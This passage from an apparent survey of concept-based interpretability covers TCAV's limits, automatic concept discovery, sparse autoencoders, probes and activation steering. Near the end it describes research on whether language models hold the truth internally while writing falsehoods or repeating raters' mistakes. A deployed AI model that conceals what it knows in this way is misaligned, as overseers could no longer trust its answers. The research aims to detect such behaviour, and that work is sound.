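Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts and checking that the similarities make sense. This can reveal entanglement but doesn't remove it. If two concepts always occur together in the examples, researchers can't determine from the activations alone which one a direction represents. They have to find or make pictures that show one concept without the other.

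### Layers that disagree

An analyst also has to choose a layer, and the choice can change or even reverse the result. In a network trained on the Elements dataset, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, even though shapes were easy to read from both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes raised the score for tigers and leopards in a late layer, but tests on earlier layers suggested no sensitivity to them.

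Nicolson and colleagues proved that CAVs in two layers can have the same effect on every picture only if the function between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with every step along the CAV. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, shows why real networks fail this condition. Raising an activation from 2 to 3 raises the output by 1, but raising it from −3 to −2 changes nothing, so no single vector added in the later layer can match both cases.

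To see how common disagreement is, they scored each pair of concept and class from 0, where the layers split evenly between positive and negative influence, to 1, where all the layers agree. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes. But 23% of the Elements pairs and 14% of the ImageNet pairs scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the others.

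Nicolson and colleagues advise testing several layers. Agreement between layers adds some confidence, although layers can also agree about CAVs that don't fit their labels, as they did in the melanoma network. Disagreement is harder to resolve. In the same network, a ruler in the picture seemed to raise the melanoma score in one layer and lower it in another. The accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one over the other.

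### Position in the picture

In a convolutional layer, a CAV has separate weights for each position in the picture. If the stripes in the example pictures are all on the left, the CAV represents "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues show this with a map of the length of the CAV's weight vector at each position.

In the melanoma study, the map for "dark borders" was strong mainly at the top of the picture, though a border can be on any side. Randomly flipping the example pictures improved the CAV's accuracy but hardly changed the map. Where the borders appeared in the examples was therefore only part of the cause, and the network seems to represent dark borders unevenly.

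Because a CAV can depend on where a concept appears in an image, analysts can compare CAVs for different locations to check whether a network treats the concept the same way in each. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and made separate CAVs for stripes on each side. The left-hand CAV had a high score for this class, while the right-hand CAV's score often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors.

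### Concepts without a single direction

A concept may not correspond to one direction, though all of these remedies assume that it does. Suppose pictures with a concept produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and pictures without it produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both sets of activations have the mean (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates the two sets.

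Crabbé and van der Schaar dropped this assumption in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022). They represent a concept as a region of activation space that can have a curved boundary or several parts. A classifier finds the region by measuring how similar a new picture's activations are to those of the examples. In their tests, regions captured where concepts lie better than single vectors did, and the resulting explanations agreed more closely with human annotations. They also report that the explanations withstand adversarial changes and shifts in background.

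Regions take longer to compute than vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau found that computing time grows with the square of the number of random pictures for regions, but in proportion to that number for vectors. A region also provides no single direction to add to a network's activations or remove from them. A more flexible boundary doesn't correct a biased choice of examples either. If the striped pictures contain grass, the region can include grass as well.

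### Concepts harder to learn than the class

The explanation "the network recognises bathrooms by their toilets" suggests that the network detects the toilet first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is doubtful if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers for Broden's concepts on the features of a standard ResNet18 and compared the classifiers' average precision with that of a scene network on its own classes. Average precision is higher when the correct pictures are ranked first, and they adjusted it for how common each label was.

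The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For a set of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts such as body parts and colours and 65.9% for species. Interpretable Basis Decomposition is a method that splits a prediction into contributions from concept vectors and a remainder. The five main concepts in its explanation of "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder to learn than "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, although "toilet" came close at 39.9%.

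Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That rule may be too strict, because a network could combine weak evidence for a toilet, a bathtub and a shower into a confident prediction of "bathroom" even if it could not reliably detect any of the three separately. Still, if a concept is hard to learn, an analyst should suspect that it merely accompanies the class.

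### Correlation and cause

TCAV measures a causal effect in a limited sense, namely how the class score changes when the activations move along the CAV. But the CAV is computed from example pictures, so it can also reflect other features that correlate with the concept in those pictures. If the striped pictures usually contain grass, a step along the "stripes" vector may raise the class score only because the network responds to grass.

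The direct remedy is to change the concept in the picture and leave everything else as it was. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, the causal concept effect, or CaCE:

CaCE = E[score | do(concept present)] − E[score | do(concept absent)]

Here E is an average over pictures, and "do" means setting the concept deliberately instead of selecting pictures that happen to have it. Suppose a network responds only to grass. Its class score will be higher on average for pictures with stripes, because they tend to contain grass. But painting stripes on an animal without changing the background won't change the score, so the CaCE of stripes is zero.

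This requires pictures that differ in only one concept. Pahde and colleagues could easily add timestamps, but an irregular vascular structure is much harder to add to a photograph of skin without changing anything else. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using image generators to make such pictures. But a generator learns from ordinary photographs, so it may add the grass along with the stripes.

### How many concepts can people use?

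Even a correct explanation is of little use if people can't follow it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed some of them explanations that scored scenes by adding up points for the concepts present. Each person in this group marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were in each of ten pictures and saw the resulting scores for four possible scenes. Another group saw ten example pictures per scene instead of concepts.

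| Type of explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Network's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25%. For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the concepts a participant marked gave the highest score to the scene the network had actually chosen. The study included only pictures for which perfect marking would have led to the network's answer, so the errors came from participants missing concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. The small advantage over example pictures is weak evidence that concepts help, because results varied widely between participants.

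When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants to weigh simplicity against accuracy, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers therefore propose an upper limit of 32, based mostly on these preferences. Participants were slower and less thorough with 32 concepts than with 8, but predicted the network's answer about equally well, so the results give little reason to use more than 8.

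## Can concepts be found without a list written in advance?

Network dissection and TCAV both miss any concept that the analyst didn't think to include. Some researchers still studied single units but made the labels more flexible. Others let an algorithm search for directions and named them afterwards.

### Combining the listed concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept network dissection's masks and IoU score but allowed a label to be a formula built with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a set of pictures contains 200 pixels of water, 100 of them blue, and a unit fires only on 50 pixels of grey water. The label "water" has an IoU of 50/200, or 0.25, and "water AND NOT blue" has 50/100, or 0.5.

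With 1,105 concepts, there are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. They start with the best single concepts, extend each with every other concept, keep the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the mean IoU of the best label rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Some increase was to be expected because raising the maximum length adds candidates without removing any.

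The formulas themselves are more informative. Network dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best ten-concept formula had an IoU of 0.17 and included tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, so the unit apparently detects most kinds of sports ground. Another unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. A formula can therefore help reveal a concept outside the list, but a person still has to recognise it.

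Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic. These judgments depend heavily on the inspector. For the rails unit, for example, three words that seemed unrelated described a single visual pattern.

They also labelled units in a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Many units matched crude rules, such as firing when the first sentence contains "man" and the second doesn't. In the scene network, accuracy tended to be higher on inputs where well-explained units were active (a correlation of 0.31). In the language network the correlation was −0.60, probably because any unit that a short formula can describe relies on a shortcut.

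Beam search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) gives a search method that is certain to find it. The formulas also describe only a unit's highest activations, so La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide the activations into several ranges and find a formula for each.

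### Describing a unit in a sentence

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list with free text. Their method, MILAN, takes the 15 pictures that activate a unit most strongly and marks the regions where it fires. Call these regions E. MILAN then looks for the description d with the highest value of:

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

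The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe these regions as d. The second lowers the score of phrases that people use for many units, and λ, set to 0.2, controls the size of this penalty. Suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 in general, while "splashes of water" has 0.1 and 0.001. An ordinary captioning program would choose "objects". With natural logarithms, MILAN's scores are −1.15 for "objects" and −0.92 for "splashes of water", so it chooses "splashes of water", the more specific phrase.

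Hernandez and colleagues trained the two models that estimate these probabilities on 60,000 descriptions that crowd workers had written for about 20,000 units in seven networks. They then tested MILAN on networks left out of training, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Agreement with human descriptions was 0.31 to 0.38 for MILAN, 0.21 to 0.25 for network dissection and 0.01 to 0.03 for logical formulas.

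This comparison favours MILAN, which was trained on the same kind of sentences it was scored against. A formula with ANDs and NOTs will hardly resemble a human description even when it is correct. A fairer baseline is the same captioning model without the penalty on common phrases, which scored 0.27 to 0.34. MILAN also made some odd mistakes, such as describing a unit that responded to animals, food and musical instruments as "noodle dishes".

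Hernandez and colleagues treat these scores as a sanity check and argue that the descriptions should be judged by their usefulness. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on pictures of ten classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half of them. Its accuracy was 58.8% on pictures with random names in the corner and 69.9% on pictures without them. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, while deleting units without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point. This is good evidence that the descriptions identified units the classifier used to recognize the names, although most of the lost accuracy was not recovered.

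MILAN also found 142 units that respond to human faces in networks trained on pictures with blurred faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on unblurred pictures. Someone who assumed that blurring had kept the networks from learning about faces might never have tested for these units.

### Matching units with an image-text model

MILAN needs thousands of human descriptions before it can label anything. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided this by using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors. Their method has three steps:

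1. CLIP scores how well every candidate word fits every picture in a large collection. The candidates are usually the 20,000 most common English words, and the pictures need no labels.
2. The network under study processes the same pictures, and the method records each unit's average activation on each one.
3. Each unit gets the word that best fits the pictures that activate it most, with a penalty for words that also fit the top pictures of many other units.

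Oikarinen and Weng scored the labels on units in a network's last layer, where the correct label is the name of the class. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect chose the correct name out of 1,000 for 95% of units. When they replaced the ImageNet pictures with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, accuracy fell to 46%. On a scene network, with both methods choosing from Broden's concepts, CLIP-Dissect was correct for 58% of units and network dissection for 44%.

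Output units are an easy case because each is trained to respond to one named class, but hidden units may not correspond to any word. When Oikarinen and Weng evaluated the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units, they found a good match for 65.5% on average.

CLIP-Dissect's main practical advantage is speed. It labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN, over 4 hours for network dissection and over 14 hours for logical formulas. But it ignores where in a picture a unit fires, which makes colours and textures harder to identify, and it shares CLIP's weakness on specialised subjects such as astronomy. It also still uses a list of concepts, though adding a word to the list takes no labelling.

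### Language models as labellers

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues applied the idea to text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a unit in another model and describes what the passages have in common. The explaining model then uses the description to predict the unit's activations on text, and the researchers score the description by comparing these predictions with the real activations.

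Having a language model write the labels has become the usual way to label very large numbers of units, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), since nobody can inspect 100,000 of them by hand. But the labels can be badly wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found a learned feature that separated Italian places from others almost perfectly, though the language model had described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

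One problem with descriptions written from top-activating examples is that a unit's top examples can suggest a different meaning in each collection of text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. A more fluent labeller doesn't fix this, and may make a false pattern sound more convincing.

### Clustering pieces of pictures

Better labels are of little help if the concept isn't in a single unit. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore automated the other half of the problem in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). Their method, ACE, finds concept vectors for a class without any concept pictures:

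1. It cuts pictures of the class into segments of several sizes, so that both a wheel and a whole car can be a segment.
2. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the empty space with a fixed value and records the activations in one layer.
3. It groups segments with similar activations by K-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
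4. It discards clusters that look like outliers, such as those whose segments all come from one picture, and ranks the rest by TCAV score.

*ConceptExplainer* (2022), a later tool that uses ACE, by default cuts each of 50 pictures three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It then sorts the resulting segments, about 7,250 in total, into ten concepts.

ACE removes the need to guess the concepts in advance, but a person still has to look at each cluster and decide what it shows. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that ACE finds only concepts that appear as connected patches of pixels. A patch on a plain background is an unusual input for a network trained on whole photographs, so some clusters may reflect the filled-in background. Because each segment belongs to only one cluster, a striped leg has to count as either "stripes" or "leg".

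### Are the concepts sufficient?

ACE can rank the concepts it finds, but an analyst can't tell from the ranking whether important ones are missing. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed measuring completeness, meaning how well the network's predictions can be reproduced from the concept scores alone. If a zebra classifier's predictions can be recovered from scores for stripes, legs and grass, those three concepts are nearly complete. If they can't, the network is using something else. Yeh and colleagues also search for a set of concepts that is as complete as possible, while encouraging interpretable concepts.

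ConceptSHAP adapts the Shapley value from game theory to divide the credit among the concepts. A concept's score is the completeness it adds, averaged over every order in which the concepts could be added. Suppose stripes alone give a completeness of 0.6, grass alone 0.3, and both together 0.7. Stripes add 0.6 when they come first and 0.4 when they come second, so their score is 0.5. Grass adds 0.3 or 0.1, so its score is 0.2. The scores add up to the total of 0.7, so the overlap is not counted twice.

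Completeness helps detect explanations that leave things out, but it doesn't make a concept meaningful. A layer's units are together complete by definition, since the later layers calculate the prediction from them alone. The randomly rotated units from the AlexNet experiment are also complete, although they matched far fewer concepts. A high completeness score is therefore informative only for a small set of concepts that people can understand.

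### Factorising the activations

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) replaced ACE's clusters with a method that lets one piece of a picture contain several concepts. The researchers collected the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the network and not the correct labels. They cut the pictures into rectangular crops, which need no filling, and recorded each crop's activations as one row of a table A.

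CRAFT then applies non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates A as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers. One contains the concept vectors, and the other gives the amount of each concept in each crop. For example, a crop might be 2 parts "saw blade" and 1 part "tree trunk". Because no number is negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out.

If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer into sub-concepts, on the reasoning that later layers merge different concepts from the same class. Fel and colleagues asked people to find the one crop in five that came from a different concept. Accuracy among people without machine learning expertise rose from 61% for the original concepts to 67% for the sub-concepts. Experts' accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, but this increase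 was not statistically significant.

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with the total Sobol index. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, passes the changed activations through the rest of the network and records the class score. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the variation in that score that remains when every other concept is held fixed, averaged over the values at which the others are fixed. Unlike a derivative, the index measures the effect of large changes, including removing a concept completely. When Fel and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster if they ranked the concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score.

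In one example from the CRAFT paper, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT's two main concepts for this prediction were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

The paper also tested whether explanations help people predict a network's answers on new pictures. Each score below is the accuracy of people who saw explanations divided by the accuracy of people who saw none, so 1 means no benefit.

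| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best saliency map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT was clearly the most helpful in the first task, which involved a biased classifier, and about as good as the best saliency maps in the second. In the third, which concerned the network's more complicated errors, people did worse with either concept method than with no explanation. This is a better test than the one in the TCAV paper, because people actually used the concept explanations. The results give little reason to expect these explanations to help with errors that are hard to understand.

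### One equation with different constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that these methods solve versions of the same problem. Let A be a table with one row for each of n crops and one column for each of p units. The aim is to find tables U and V such that:

A ≈ UVᵀ

V contains k concept vectors, each with p entries. U contains the amount of every concept in every crop. Each crop's activations are therefore approximately u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_k v_k. All the methods minimise the squared difference between A and UVᵀ, but they restrict U and V differently:

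| Method | Restriction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Each crop has exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis | The vectors in V are perpendicular and have length one | Concepts can have negative amounts |
| NMF (CRAFT) | U and V have no negative entries | Concepts can only add up |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network calculates U from A, with at most K nonzero entries per row | Each input uses a few concepts from a large set |

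A two-unit example shows how much the restrictions matter. Suppose a crop with a lamp has activations (4, 0), one with a car has (0, 4), and one with both has (4, 4). Each method looks for two concepts.

NMF finds the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which stand for "lamp" and "car", and describes the third crop as 4 parts of each. K-means must group the third crop with either the lamp or the car. If the third crop is grouped with the lamp, the cluster's centre is (4, 2), which matches neither crop. Principal component analysis finds (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. These vectors reconstruct all three crops perfectly, but they stand for "lamp plus car" and "lamp minus car", which few people would choose as concepts.

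All three methods use the same activations, so the differences between the concepts they find come from the restrictions each method imposes. An analyst who runs only one method can easily mistake a property of that method for a property of the network.

Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten ImageNet classes. In ResNet-50, principal component analysis had the lowest reconstruction error (0.54, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means), as theory guarantees. But its concepts changed most when the researchers used different subsets of the pictures. K-means was the most stable, with NMF close behind. Principal component analysis may also miss a dog's head in a set of dog pictures, because it finds what varies between pictures and every picture has a head.

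They recommend NMF as a compromise. An error of 0.57 still means that the unexplained part of the activations is more than half as large as the activations themselves. But the concepts may include what matters for the prediction, which is a reason to check their completeness separately.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

ACE and CRAFT usually look for a few concepts in one class. A sparse autoencoder learns a much larger set from many kinds of input, typically with between 2 and 100 times as many directions as the layer has units. It consists of two steps:

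z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc) and x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations x into a long list z, whose entries researchers call features. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ by adding up one direction for each active feature. Training minimises the squared error of x̂ plus a penalty on the number of active features, so that the autoencoder represents each input with only a few directions.

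Each feature has two sets of weights, one in the encoder for detecting it and one in the decoder for rebuilding the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use the decoder's weights as the concept's direction because, as Haufe and colleagues explain, the best weights for detecting something also correct for noise.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but a second training run can produce a different set of features, so they are not a definitive list of the concepts in the network. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces another form of sparse coding that gives more consistent results across runs and concentrates information in a few directions about as well as a sparse autoencoder does.

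### Can sparse autoencoders find a known concept?

If an autoencoder has separated a model's concepts, one of its features should detect a given concept about as well as a direction trained to do so. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* on two versions of Gemma 2, a Google language model. They took 500 concepts from existing descriptions of autoencoder features and had another language model write texts with and without each concept. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept.

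The results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a detector ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Counting words | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.695 |

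The last result is striking because each concept was the description of the feature being tested. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the score rose to 0.917. So the autoencoders often had a good direction for the concept, but the description was attached to a different direction. The automatic labels caused much of the failure, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

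Counting words did almost as well as the best feature, so the test is weak evidence about anything more abstract than vocabulary. The training texts may also have helped the supervised methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so a direction trained on them could partly reflect which model wrote the text. The test set reduced this advantage by including misleading texts from GPT-4o-mini that used related words in another sense.

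Jørgensen and Hansen tried to improve the labels. They matched features to users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. Strengthening these features made Gemma write about the tagged subject nearly as well as LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute, had done in *AxBench*, though still less well than asking Gemma to write about the subject. They used different concepts from Wu and colleagues and selected the features that matched best, so the result shows what good features can do, rather than typical ones.

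Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test of detection, with 113 data sets on subjects such as grammar, emotions and athletes' sports. They made the test more favorable to autoencoders by training a probe on up to 128 features at once. They then tested whether a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data would get a better final result by including the autoencoder probe. Including it made the result slightly worse when data was plentiful, and brought no meaningful improvement when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

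An earlier study reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes that combine information from a whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced such an advantage on 19.6% of 60 data sets when the ordinary probe used only the last word or word fragment. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probe also used the whole text, so most of the apparent benefit came from restricting the ordinary probe to the end of the text.

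They also tested whether features generalise better than probes, and found that features often generalise worse. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The description "mentions of living rooms" fit the examples it was based on, but it misleadingly suggested that the feature detected the concept across languages.

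The pattern also appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* reports that a linear probe predicted the error in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single feature passed the researchers' tests for that property. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) suggests that the penalty on active features may be a cause, since it can reduce the contrast between a feature's strongest and moderate responses.

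These results are not very surprising, because a probe learns from labels for the concept and can use every unit in the layer. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a slight advantage. For a concept that someone can already name and illustrate, the evidence favours a supervised direction, and the difference of means is usually good enough.

The stronger argument for autoencoders is that they can reveal something nobody thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but did not match many of the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar data set. A majority vote of three language models classed 25% of the sampled labels as wrong. The researchers later found that an ordinary probe could also have exposed the problem. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably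 more accurate than the probe, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

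## How do probes and steering vectors in language models differ from concept activation vectors?

Concept activation vectors, linear probes and steering vectors are all directions in activation space, and researchers often compute them the same way. They differ mainly in how researchers use them. A probe reads a property from the activations. TCAV calculates how a class score would respond to a tiny step along the direction. A steering method takes a much larger step while the model runs, which changes what the model writes.

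A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a logit for every token that could come next. Each layer has a separate activation vector for each token, so researchers have to choose a token as well as a layer. Many choose the last token, because in most of these models only its activations can reflect the whole text. Most of the methods below work on the residual stream.

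### From a derivative to a push

Let a be the activations, v a direction of length one, and h the part of the network that turns a into a score. In TCAV the score is the logit for a class such as "zebra". In a language model it could be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Steering replaces a with a + αv, where α, the steering strength, is the length of the step. Kim and colleagues defined the sensitivity S as the derivative of h along v, so for small α:

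h(a + αv) − h(a) ≈ αS

S therefore predicts the effect of steering. If h is linear, the prediction is exact for a step of any length. Otherwise the error grows roughly with α², and a long step can have the opposite effect to a short one.

Take h = 3a₁ − a₂² at the point a = (1, 1), with v = (0.6, 0.8). The gradient there is (3, −2), so S = 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, and TCAV would count this input as one where the concept raises the score. The exact change is:

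3(0.6α) − [(1 + 0.8α)² − 1] = 0.2α − 0.64α²

At α = 0.1 the score rises by 0.0136, a little less than the predicted 0.02. At α = 0.3125 there is no gain, and at α = 1 the score is 0.44 lower than before the step. Pfau and colleagues were steering in this sense in 2021 when they took a fixed-size step along a CAV, though they used it only to measure a concept's influence.

Real language models behave similarly. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) steered eleven of them along differences of means. As α increased, the probability of most words related to the concept rose, peaked and fell again, while a few words came to dominate. With strong steering towards "joy", the likeliest next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The concept as a whole usually kept getting more likely even as the probability of individual words fell.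 With extremely large steps, the output no longer depended on the prompt, because the model rescales its activations to a standard size before computing the logits, and once αv is far larger than everything else, v alone determines the result.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model where each concept is a separate set of words, steering increases the error in predicting ordinary text in proportion to α² when α is near zero. Their measurements on real models showed the same pattern. The intended effect of a small step grows in proportion to α, so halving the step halves that effect but cuts the added error to a quarter. This helps to explain why modest steering can change a model's output without ruining it.

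The TCAV score has a steering counterpart. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures reliability by the share of inputs for which steering moves the difference between two logits the wrong way. For very small steps, and excluding inputs where S is exactly zero, this share is one minus the TCAV score for the same difference. Both measures count only the sign of each effect, so the thesis also reports the average size of the effect.

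### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, without using true-or-false labels. People can't always supply reliable labels, and a model trained to imitate people or to please raters may learn to repeat their mistakes.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts by answering each yes-no question both ways. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". The researchers record the activations for each, then subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from the first and the average of all the "No" texts from the second. Without this step, a probe could simply detect the final word. They then train a linear probe that outputs a probability of truth for each text, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for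 "No", by minimising a loss with two parts:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 from the first part and 0.01 from the second. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0 from the first part and 0.25 from the second, while one that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1 from the first and 0 from the second.

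Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the search can find a direction for either truth or falsehood. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, which uses a little information from the labels. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels.

Contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over ten data sets and five of the six models tested. The sixth model was left out because it had been trained on most of the data. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that balanced "yes" and "no", and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Results varied widely between models. Compared with the model's own answers, the search was almost 13 points more accurate on T5 and 2 points less accurate on RoBERTa.

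Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the search rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues had hoped to show that a model can retain the truth internally while imitating false text. But they found that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models as wrongly answered ones, so the unfamiliar format alone may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. The misleading questions had little effect on the accuracy of most of the other models.

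Unlike TCAV, contrast-consistent search only reads information from a model's activations. Burns and colleagues did not move the activations along the direction they found, so their results concern what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

### Steering with a single pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, did the reverse and changed the output without training any probe. Their method, activation addition, can be written in four steps:

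1. Run the model on two short prompts that differ in the desired property, such as "Love" and "Hate", after padding the shorter one to the same number of tokens.
2. Subtract the second prompt's activations from the first's in one layer, position by position.
3. Multiply the result by a coefficient that sets the strength.
4. Add it to the activations of the user's prompt at a chosen position, and let the model continue from there.

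The unsteered model continued the opening "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

To measure the effect, Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, towards weddings. With steering applied at the best layer, more than 90% of its continuations contained a word such as "bride" or "honeymoon", compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also made the model better at predicting real text about weddings and hardly affected its predictions for other text. Toxicity was harder to change. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering reduced the average toxicity of continuations from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT, a 2022 model, and from 0.114 to 0.108 in LLaMA-3. In OPT, it also made the text less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

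An activation-addition vector is a difference of means computed from one prompt on each side. It takes very little compute, but without more examples to average over, the vector also captures any unrelated differences between the two prompts. *Contrastive activation addition*, a later version, uses two sets of prompts instead. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes it as "difference in means" steering, the same method Larsen and colleagues used in 2015 to add glasses to faces.

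### Probing first, then steering

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) combined probing and steering in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and matched the questions with its lists of true and false answers to make 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs.

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B, rather than on the residual stream, to tell true answers from false ones. Attention heads are small components, many to a layer, that carry information from one token's position to another. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best one was right 83.3% of the time on pairs held back from training.

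They found that probes were about 40 points more accurate at classifying answers than the model was at answering questions, and took this as a sign that the model had information about the truth that it failed to express. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, since judging a supplied answer is easier than producing one, and the probes were trained on labelled examples.

The probes decided where to intervene. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by probe accuracy, chose the best 48, and changed each one's output x at every token the model generated:

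x → x + ασθ

Here θ is the truthful direction for that head and σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, so a given α shifts the activations by the same number of standard deviations in each head. Because the added vector is always the same, an engineer can add it permanently to the model's bias terms, and the steered model then runs as fast as the original.

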